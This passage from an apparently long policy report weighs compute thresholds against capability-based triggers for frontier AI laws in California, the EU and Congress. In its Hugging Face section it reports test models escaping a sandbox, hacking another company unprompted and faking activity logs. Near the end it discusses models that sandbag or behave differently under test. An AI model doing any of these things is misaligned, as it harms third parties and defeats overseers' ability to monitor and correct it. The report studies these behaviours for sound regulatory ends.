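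A training-compute cutoff does not count the compute a model uses to answer questions. Suppose Model B makes 100 attempts at a question, each 10,000 tokens long. That takes 4×10^16 operations, 50 times as many as Model A needs for a single answer of 1,000 tokens. B would have to answer 30 million questions this way before its running compute matched its small training total. Any customer can pay for the extra attempts without changing that training total.

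Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools, and that Claude Code, a program that connects Claude to a programmer's files and software, makes the same model far better at coding. Ansari finds that neither the EU's presumption nor Biden's order addressed such use of a finished model.

Inference compute also affects how many models in the six-model table count as misses. DeepSeek let R1 and the models distilled from it write up to 32,768 tokens per answer and limited the other models to about 8,000. Some of R1's lead over V3 therefore comes from longer answers, though R1 learned to use them well through its extra training.

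A regulator who finds a capable model below the line can partly separate these causes. The regulator can first retest the model with the same tools and tokens per answer as an older model trained with equal compute. If the advantage mostly disappears, it came from inference, and no change in how training compute is counted would have caught it. If the advantage remains, the developer's records should show whether the model was distilled from another model. If it wasn't, the advantage probably comes from better algorithms or data, and a lower cutoff could cover the model.

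### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

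SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack to the state. According to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, on the San Francisco news site Mission Local, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He could have meant the threshold for the seriousness of the incident or for the compute used to train the models, and there are arguments for both readings.

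According to KQED, the incident was not reportable because the Act covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exclusion applies only to that category, and only to evaluations designed to bring out such deception, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local describes an investigation by the research group METR, which found that the agents also faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could therefore argue that the incident was reportable, although the higher risk of catastrophe would be hard to prove.

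The state's later statement also points to the definition. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI asked California in August to extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation and to cover conduct that could break through another company's security. OpenAI knows how much compute its models took, and if they were below the cutoff, this request would have done little to bring them under the law. But the company may have preferred a change that left the cutoff alone.

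McCandlish, citing a California review, says the incident fell outside the law because the law relied on the 10^26 compute threshold alone. The review is probably the report by the state's Government Operations Agency that the governor released on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the report's main recommendations. One is to expand incident reporting, which fits KQED's explanation. Another is for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies. That would make a compute cutoff less important, but it doesn't show that the cutoff kept the July incident outside the law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

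McCandlish's explanation holds only if training the OpenAI models took 10^26 operations or fewer, and only OpenAI's records could confirm that. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed, which supports the explanation slightly. Mission Local takes her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident, but a company can't meet those until something goes wrong, so she may have been talking about compute. Even if she was, her remark describes 2025, and the models in the break-in were newer.

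Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill also had a cutoff of 10^26, along with its cost test. If McCandlish is right about the compute, SB 1047 probably would not have covered the incident.

Both explanations can be true, because a developer has to report an incident only if the model is a frontier model and the incident is of a listed kind. The table shows what each amendment would have achieved, assuming the state read the definition of an incident correctly.

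| Amendment | If the models were above 10^26 | If they were below |
|---|---|---|
| Wider definition of an incident | OpenAI must report | No report |
| Lower compute cutoff | No report | No report |
| Both | OpenAI must report | OpenAI must report, if the models exceed the new cutoff |

On that reading, a lower compute threshold would not have been enough in either case. The break-in is therefore strong evidence that SB 53 defines incidents too narrowly, but only weak evidence about its threshold. The Claude disclosure is much better evidence that the threshold misses capable models.

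## Setting the number and keeping it up to date

A lower cutoff would cover many of the capable models that 10^26 misses, but any fixed number goes out of date. Developers use more compute for training every year, so more models cross the cutoff, including some that nobody considers dangerous. Training also becomes more efficient, so a growing number of capable models stay below it. Raising the cutoff helps with the first problem but makes the second worse.

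The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* argues that the compute thresholds now in law have no strong technical basis. No model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when President Biden's order adopted that threshold. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first to reach it, in February 2025.

### How long a cutoff covers an ability

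Suppose Model A is the first model with some dangerous ability, and the compute needed for that ability halves every year. This is a cautious assumption, since the estimate cited earlier is a halving every nine months.

| Years after Model A | Compute needed for the ability | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9×10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 9.6×10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 4.8×10^25 | No | Yes |
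| 3 | 2.4×10^25 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 1.2×10^25 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 6.0×10^24 | No | No |

If an ability needs C operations now and the requirement halves every H years, it reaches a cutoff T after

H × log₂(C/T)

years. For Model A's ability that is about 11 months for the American cutoff and four years and three months for the European one. With a halving every nine months, the times fall to about eight and a half months and three years and two months.

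Lowering the cutoff tenfold always covers the ability for about 3.3 more halvings, which is a little over three years in this example, or two and a half at the faster pace. To keep covering the ability indefinitely, a legislature would have to halve the cutoff every year. After ten years the cutoff would be 1.9×10^23 operations, and at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

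These times show when the most efficient developer could fall below the cutoff. Less efficient developers would stay covered for longer. A cutoff also may not need to cover an ability forever. If the ability is finding flaws in software, four years gives defenders time to find and fix many of them with the same models. It is harder to see what would make help with biological weapons harmless in that time.

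### Forecasts of how many models cross the line

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed each cutoff up to 2028. They start with the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and they chose the weights by judgement. They assume that 40% of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% of training compute typically went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, such as the largest model's share of compute.

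The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of models covered by the rules grows by more each year. Kumar and Manning warn that this could strain regulators. They suggest that governments either hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or exempt some models altogether.

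As a check, they applied their method to 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. This is limited support, because they had used data from those same years to build the method. The counts also don't directly measure a regulator's workload. The database behind them covers notable models, so it probably misses some models, but it includes Chinese models that may never be sold in the EU or the United States.

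In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2027 estimates range from about 10 in a cautious scenario to about 80 in an aggressive one. Since both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database, their agreement adds little confidence in either. Epoch AI counts only separate large training runs, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model. The count would be higher under a law that treats each released version as a new model.

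The actual counts are less certain than the forecasts might suggest. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25, and another 22 that it thinks are below that level but might not be. Only Grok 3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10^26, have estimates above 10^26. The entries stop in mid-2025, so they can't show whether the forecasts for 2026 were right.

Even the list's classifications are uncertain near a cutoff. Where a developer discloses little, Epoch AI often infers a model's compute from its test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5×10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which is above the European cutoff, but the true figure is just under 8×10^24. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true total could be as low as 5×10^25. If it is that low,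 Grok 3 is the only model on the list above 10^26.

More recent chip data fit the forecasts' assumption of fast growth. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Kumar and Manning assumed, in the lower of their two growth estimates, that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year. But more chips don't necessarily lead to more models above 10^26, since most of the Claude models of 2026 stayed below it.

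### Cutoffs that move with the largest model

A law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far, instead of setting a fixed number. As Kumar and Manning describe it, the regulator would identify the largest existing model at the start of each quarter and use it to set the threshold for models trained in the next three months.

A threshold set relative to the largest model would give the regulator a steadier workload. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, from 2025 to 2028. With fixed thresholds, their medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 and 34 above 10^26 in 2028. But only the median is steady. The count in any one year could be anywhere from 6 to 35, so a regulator would still need some spare staff. A narrower band, within a factor of about three, gives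 medians of 6 to 8 models a year.

The drawback is that one company's training run changes the rules for everyone else. When xAI released Grok 3, the cutoff would have become 4.6×10^25 FLOP. A new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8×10^25 FLOP, would then have been exempt, though it would have been no safer than if it had been released before Grok 3. The regulator would also have to know how much compute the largest run used, which companies generally keep secret, and publish the resulting cutoff so that other developers could plan.

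Relative cutoffs do especially badly with efficient models. Suppose Model A is the largest model when it appears, the compute needed to match its ability halves every year, and the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, the trend Epoch AI extrapolates. The ratio of the largest run's compute to the compute needed to match A then grows 9.2-fold a year. After about 12 months, a new model could match A with less than a tenth of the largest run's compute and so be exempt. The fixed American cutoff would cover models with A's ability for at least as long, and the European one for more than three years longer. Model C, at 31% of A's compute, would be covered if its developer trained it straight away, but a model like it trained nine months later would be exempt. Model B would never be covered.

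Whether this matters depends on what the law is for. Kumar and Manning point out that a relative cutoff makes more sense if a model's risk comes partly from its position relative to the frontier than if it comes from the absolute amount of compute. A legislator who mainly fears new, untested abilities could accept a relative cutoff, because those abilities have usually appeared first in the largest models. But a model that can help a novice make a weapon remains dangerous after someone else trains a larger one, so a relative cutoff alone is a poor choice for that kind of risk. Legislators could still use one to choose which models get the most demanding tests, and set a lower fixed cutoff for the basic duties.

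### Who can change the number

Laws can also keep a fixed number and provide a way to revise it. The EU and California have very different procedures.

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law without new legislation. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

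The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper hardware makes large training runs common, so a regulator short of staff may want to raise it. The article does not rank these reasons or set a review date, so the Commission could leave the threshold unchanged for years.

California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to SB 53's definitions but cannot make them. Each year, it must review the compute threshold, who counts as a frontier developer, and how large a developer must be to face the full duties. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026.

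The department's first report is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the official register entry for these reports, showed none filed as of 7 August 2026. Publication was still unconfirmed in early December, so nobody outside the state government can say whether the department will recommend keeping the 10^26 threshold. The Government Operations Agency's November report, discussed above, is a separate document.

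Even a prompt recommendation would take time to have any effect. A bill passed in 2027 would normally come into force on 1 January 2028. At the nine-month pace, the compute needed for a given ability falls by 60% in a year, so if the department recommends a number suited to January 2027, it will be too high by the time it applies.

| | Who reviews the number | When | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
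| EU AI Act | European Commission | When it sees a need | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology | Yearly, from 1 January 2027 | The legislature |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 | Probably only Congress |
| Anthropic's proposal | A government agency | At least yearly | Not specified |

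The Center for Data Innovation considers yearly reassessment too weak. It wants Congress to direct the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. An agency would update the definition faster than a legislature. It would also decide which companies the law covers, and California's legislators removed a similar power from SB 53.

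### The dispute over a federal figure

Congress has not yet passed a compute cutoff, but the figure it should use was already in dispute in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It uses the states' cutoff of 10^26, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and keeps their $500 million revenue test for large developers. It also exempts any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, which the states do not. A start-up that trained Model A before earning much money would have basic duties in California but none under this draft.

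The choice of figure matters more because the draft would, for three years, override state rules aimed specifically at the development of AI models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. If the federal figure were wrong, there would then be no state cutoff to fall back on. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose definitions are also worth checking for lawyers following the issue.

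In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes a lower threshold. Its rules would apply to developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, but only if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic adds that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

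David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that a threshold of 10^25 operations is far too low. In October, after Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, he wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used to build leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He argued that a threshold that low would burden small developers, while large laboratories could easily absorb the cost.

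He would be right if compute were the only test. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $5.6 million, which many start-ups can afford. But the framework's second condition excludes them, because a company would have to pay for about 180 such training runs a year to reach $1 billion in research spending. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the two conditions together would probably cover only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta.

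That answers Sacks's objection about start-ups for the framework, but he was criticizing the bill, so the answer applies only if the bill has the same size test. It probably does, since TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals. The text may still change. Safety advocates attacked the bill for reasons other than Sacks's, including that it would make a dangerous model harder to block (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), and Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

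Sacks has a stronger case when he says "eventually". As the industry grows, more companies will earn $500 million a year from AI, and adjusting that figure for inflation won't keep up with the growth. An established software company with enough AI revenue could become a covered developer by training a single $5.6 million model. It would hardly be a start-up, but it might be far from the frontier. The yearly review that Anthropic proposes could address this by raising the revenue figure without changing the compute cutoff.

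The comparison with leading models is less persuasive, because a model trained with a hundredth of the compute is not necessarily far behind in ability, as DeepSeek's R1 and the Claude models below 10^26 operations show. Sacks's figure suggests, however, that California's threshold of 10^26 is now about a tenth of the compute used in the largest training runs, so for now it covers roughly the same models as a relative cutoff would.

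The next table applies both proposals to the three invented models.

| Model and developer | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| A, from a large company | Covered | Covered |
| A, from a start-up with $10 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in research spending | Not covered | Covered |
| B, from the large company that made A | Not covered | Included in the company's risk reports |
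| B, from a separate small company | Not covered | Not covered |
| C, from a large company | Not covered | Covered |

Model B's entry in the third row comes from a reporting rule in the framework that has received less attention than the compute figure. Every six months, a covered developer would have to publish a report on the risks of all the models it offers to outside users, including those trained with less than 10^25 operations. A large company could not leave a distilled model out of that report on the grounds that the model's compute total is low. As the second row shows, the spending test covers a company that spends heavily before it earns anything, which a revenue test alone would miss.

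For large companies, the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 mainly affects models that fall between the two, like Model C. Covering these models would add little work, because most companies of that size already have a larger model that brings them under the rules. A lower cutoff with a company-size test therefore seems better, though it still leaves out the small company that distils Model B from someone else's model.

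## Writing a trigger based on what a model can do

A legislator who wants to cover Model B, whichever company made it, can define a covered model by what it can do. This capability trigger ignores training compute, so the same duties apply to a distilled model and a much larger one if both have the same dangerous ability. It takes more drafting than a compute cutoff because somebody has to measure the ability. The drafter has to name the ability, choose a test, say how hard the testers should try, set a pass mark, and decide who runs the test, when they run it, and what happens if the model later changes.

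### Naming the ability

The definition has to be narrow enough that ordinary useful models don't meet it. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 defined "dangerous capability" to include being able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Any chatbot that can write a convincing email could assist in a cyberattack. The draft used the phrase only as one part of its definition of catastrophic risk, where it did little harm, but a law that used it as a trigger would cover almost every language model.

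The 8 April draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was more precise. A "hazardous capability" had to enable a harm on a short list, such as cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, and that harm had to be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model".

The comparison in that last phrase matters for distilled models. If the test were whether Model B makes an attack easier than other AI models do, B would nearly always count as harmless, because Model A can already do what B does. The April draft avoided this by using an attacker with no covered model as the comparison. In June, the legislature changed the comparison to an attacker who could still use covered models that qualified for an exemption. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the change in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, and it does stop a model from counting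 as hazardous for help that exempt models already provide. But developers certified those exemptions themselves, so one mistaken certificate would have made every later model look safer.

The committee dropped the comparison because it was too broad. For example, someone whose robot stabbed people could have argued that a knife would have caused the same harm. The replacement excluded harms from information that was already public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection admitted that the replacement did not address public information that had come from another advanced model. A simpler solution is to compare the model with what a person could do using the tools available on a fixed date.

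### Choosing a test and a pass mark

Multiple-choice questions about hacking test what a model knows, but not whether it can break into anything. To test that, evaluators need to have the model attack realistic copies of computer networks. To test whether the model helps people hack, they need a trial that compares a group working with the model to a group working without it.

The result of a capability test depends heavily on elicitation, the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability, such as giving it tools, letting it try many times, removing its safeguards or fine-tuning it for the task. The April draft of SB 1047 counted a capability even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. It also required the developer to describe its testing procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it. Both rules are worth copying, but a drafter should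 add a limit on the testers' effort, because almost any model could gain the capability with enough additional training.

The same draft required developers to consider whether a model might come close to having a hazardous capability, and to allow "a reasonable margin for safety." It gave no numbers, so two careful developers could have reached opposite conclusions from the same test result. A margin has to allow for chance error in the test and for improvements users make to the model afterwards, and a drafter can set a number for each.

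### Who runs the test, and when

Executive Order 14409, the federal scheme of June 2026, bases its trigger on a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director also decides which models have reached that level, so nobody outside government can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, but they do depend on the government, and several already work for the agencies they would be checking. The arrangement therefore protects better against pressure from companies than from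 officials.

The White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), only the big companies have read it, and the preview largely left out open-source developers. The test questions need to be secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass or fail them, but the elicitation rules, the kind of task and the pass mark do not. Without that information, a small company that distils a model like B cannot tell whether the government would want to see it.

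The order lets a developer ask for an assessment while a model is in development and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to find some risks and developers may decline to take part. A mandatory rule should also apply before a company starts using a model internally. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, so a test just before release would have come too late.

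### When someone modifies the model

A small amount of training can change what a model does. In its analysis of SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited OpenAI's statement that its models' behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A change in behaviour is not necessarily a new dangerous ability, but the comparison shows why a law with a capability trigger can't use compute to determine when a model must be tested again.

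*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, instead uses changes in behaviour to decide whether a modified model counts as new. Under Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, the company would reassess a model if it was notably more capable on automated tests than the last one assessed, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. The second condition is useful because a model can become more dangerous when someone builds better tools for it, even if its weights don't change.

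### A worked clause on cyberattacks

The clause below combines these parts. Its numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would have to set the actual ones with help from security experts.

1. A general-purpose AI model is a covered model if it can, without human help, take control of computer networks defended as well as those of an ordinary hospital.
2. The Agency shall keep 100 secret test networks of that kind and replace at least 25 of them each year.
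3. A laboratory that the Agency appoints and pays shall test the model without its safeguards. The laboratory shall give it standard attack tools, fine-tune it on practice networks and allow it $50 of computing for each test network.
4. A model that takes control of 32 or more of the test networks meets the condition in paragraph 1.
5. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^23 operations shall run the Agency's free screening test. If the model reaches the published screening score, the developer shall submit it for the full test before releasing it or using it internally for any purpose except testing.
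6. The developer shall repeat the screening test every six months and after any change to the model's weights or tools. It shall submit the model again if the score has risen by five points since the last full test. A business that offers a modified version of someone else's model has the same duties for that version.

The pass mark of 32 comes from three steps. Suppose security experts judge that a model becomes dangerous once it can take control of half of such networks. The drafter subtracts ten points, because users may find better tools or methods than the laboratory did, which leaves 40%. The last eight points allow for luck. If a model's true success rate is p and the test has n networks, the standard error of its score is

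√(p(1−p)/n)

or 4.9 points when p is 40% and n is 100. A model with a true rate of 40% would score 31 or less, and so escape, only about 4% of the time. The price is some false alarms, since a model with a true rate of 25% would reach 32 about 7% of the time. With 400 networks, the pass mark could rise to 36% for the same protection and false alarms of that kind would almost disappear, but the test would cost about four times as much to run.

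This calculation accounts only for chance. If the test networks are easier or harder to break into than real hospital networks, adding more of them won't correct the result.

Model B's training took 1.2×10^24 operations, so its developer has to run the screening test. Suppose B reaches the screening score. At the price and chip speed used earlier, $50 per network buys 9×10^19 operations, enough for B to process about 2.2 billion tokens. If an attempt takes ten million tokens, B gets 225 attempts at each network. Model A, which costs 20 times as much to run, gets 11. Limiting both models to the same number of attempts would understate B's capability relative to A's, because a real attacker with a fixed budget could afford many more attempts with B.

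Suppose B takes control of 21 networks at the first attempt and 38 with its full budget. B is then covered, but a test that allowed only one attempt would have exempted it. If all the networks were equally hard and every attempt were independent, ten attempts would already raise a 21% success rate to 91%. Real networks differ in difficulty, and B would fail on some of them every time, so this made-up example puts its full-budget score at only 38.

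B's developer is covered even if it is a start-up that distilled B from another company's model. The clause also distinguishes between student models with the same compute total. If the developer had used only A's answers to mathematics problems, B might take control of five networks and stay exempt, even though its compute total would be the same.

### SB 1047's clause on equivalent performance

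California came close to passing a capability trigger in 2024. The April draft of SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to have "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This would be measured by benchmarks commonly used to assess leading models' general performance.

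This second test would have kept the law's reach from shrinking as training became more efficient. A model that needed only 10^25 operations to match the 2024 standard would have been covered. But no model on the market had passed 10^26 operations in 2024, so a developer would have had to compare its own model with one that did not exist. In an open letter quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), the AI Alliance complained that the benchmarks were undefined. That was a fair objection to the drafting, and the legislature could have met it by naming the benchmarks and scores.

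It's unclear whether the clause would have covered Model B. B probably performs as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, since its teacher, A, was trained with almost twice that much compute and later methods. But the clause required a model to be trained with enough computing power to justify expecting such performance. B's developer could have argued that 1.2×10^24 operations don't justify that expectation and that B's ability comes from its teacher. The state could have replied that anyone who distils a model from A has good reason to expect a strong result. A drafter who revives the clause should refer only to the model's performance, not to computing power.

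In the amendments of 5 June 2024, the legislature removed the clause, which was the part of the bill most likely to reach efficient models, and added the $100 million cost test. Critics had feared that the law would eventually cover smaller models, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, gave the same reason for the change at a public meeting reported in Transformer's *Wiener*: "we're not looking to cover folks who are creating smaller models".

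Mowshowitz thought the fear was misplaced because the bill already let developers exempt harmless models. Under the April draft, a developer could certify a model as safe if it performed worse on every relevant benchmark, and was no more capable in general, than another model that was already certified or that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. A small developer could have used that comparison without running any hacking tests. Later in June the committee removed this exemption too. The California Legislature's final text defined covered models by compute and cost alone.

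### A definition that an agency keeps up to date

Under the August 2026 proposal from the Center for Data Innovation, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write a capability-based definition in consultation with the private sector. One reason for the proposal is that distillation and similar methods produce models that have identical capabilities but face different rules. The proposal doesn't specify the trigger, leaving the agency to choose the test and pass mark. Consultation would help the agency find good tests, though the definition would cover the companies that know most about testing.

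In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest measuring a model's capabilities by combining its scores on several general benchmarks into one number. These benchmarks include a set of hard mathematics problems, a programming test and GPQA Diamond. The study is part of the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* and does not represent the European Commission's position.

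Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The method uses a statistical technique called principal components analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. If s_i is a model's score on benchmark i and w_i is the weight, the combined score is

S = w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + … + w_ks_k

and a model whose S is above a set threshold would have high-impact capabilities. This suits the EU's legal question, which is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and it could give the Commission a consistent basis for designating models below the compute cutoff. It suits a law about cyberattacks less well. A student that had learned hacking from its teacher and little else could have a low combined score.

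### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The requirement dates from amendments in July 2025, in which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also wanted developers to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and how they responded.

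The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold of this kind. It rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if the model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. This is close to the first paragraph of the clause above. Several companies also applied a margin for error in 2025 by adding safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous ability.

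These thresholds are useful examples for a drafter, but SB 53 doesn't use them to decide who is covered. A developer has to publish them only if it passes the law's compute and revenue tests, so a small company with Model B doesn't have to. The law also lets each company choose its own thresholds and how to test models against them. If reaching a threshold brought new legal duties, companies would have a reason to set it higher, so a law that used thresholds as a trigger would have to specify them.

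### Results that come only after training

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 1047's exemption was a catch-22 because developers had to show that a model was safe before training it, but could only show this by training it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that this put developers in an impossible position. The committee also saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill that treated all models above the cutoff as risky.

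The chamber overstated its case. The April draft let a developer train a model even if it could not rule out danger in advance, as long as it protected the model from theft, could shut it down and followed a safety plan. The developer then tested the model when training ended and could certify it at that point. A drafter can keep this order and drop the advance prediction.

Developers can also predict a distilled model's score more easily than usual. A student rarely does better than its teacher at what the teacher taught it, so the teacher's score is a rough upper limit. A developer whose teacher model took control of 15 test networks can expect its student to be exempt, while one that distils from a model with a score of 60 should prepare to be covered. This works only if the agency publishes the scores or at least a list of covered models.

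For some purposes, a test result that arrives after training is too late, however the law is drafted. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to stop dangerous models from being trained at all, and they choose compute as the trigger because officials can act on it in advance. A law that only requires risk assessments and incident reports can wait for a test result.

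### Abilities that nobody tested

Al Ramiah and colleagues' second reason for preferring compute is that tests for dangerous capabilities miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Under the clause above, a model that was very bad at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses would be exempt until the legislature added a test for virus design.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad tests to adjust a compute threshold, with a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. When a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier one, the regulator lowers the threshold to match. Suppose Model C matches A's general performance with 31% of A's compute. A threshold of 10^26 operations would then fall to 3.1×10^25, and C would be covered for all its abilities, whether or not they were tested. The regulator would have to leave distilled models out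 of the calculation, because one that matched A with Model B's compute would lower the threshold to about 6×10^23, which would cover many weak models. The method therefore helps to cover efficient models like C, but not B.

A drafter who wants to cover B and still guard against unknown dangers can keep a compute threshold alongside the capability trigger and give the agency power to add a test quickly when a new danger appears.

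### Effort, tools and models that hold back

The clause fixes the tools and budget in the rules, which makes results from different laboratories comparable. But the tools will go out of date as attackers find better ones. The six-monthly screening partly addresses this problem, provided that the agency updates the tools along with the questions.

Models that behave differently during tests are harder to deal with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, or a developer might train it to.

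Fine-tuning is the best available answer to models that hide their abilities during testing. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough. This is encouraging, but the models had not decided on their own to hide anything, so it doesn't prove that fine-tuning would work on a model that actively resisted. Testers can also compare test results with logs from ordinary use, and treat a model as covered if it does something in practice that it failed to do in the test. To guard against dishonest developers, the April draft of SB 1047 required developers who certified a model as safe before training to state their reasons under penalty of perjury.

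### Tests that become too easy

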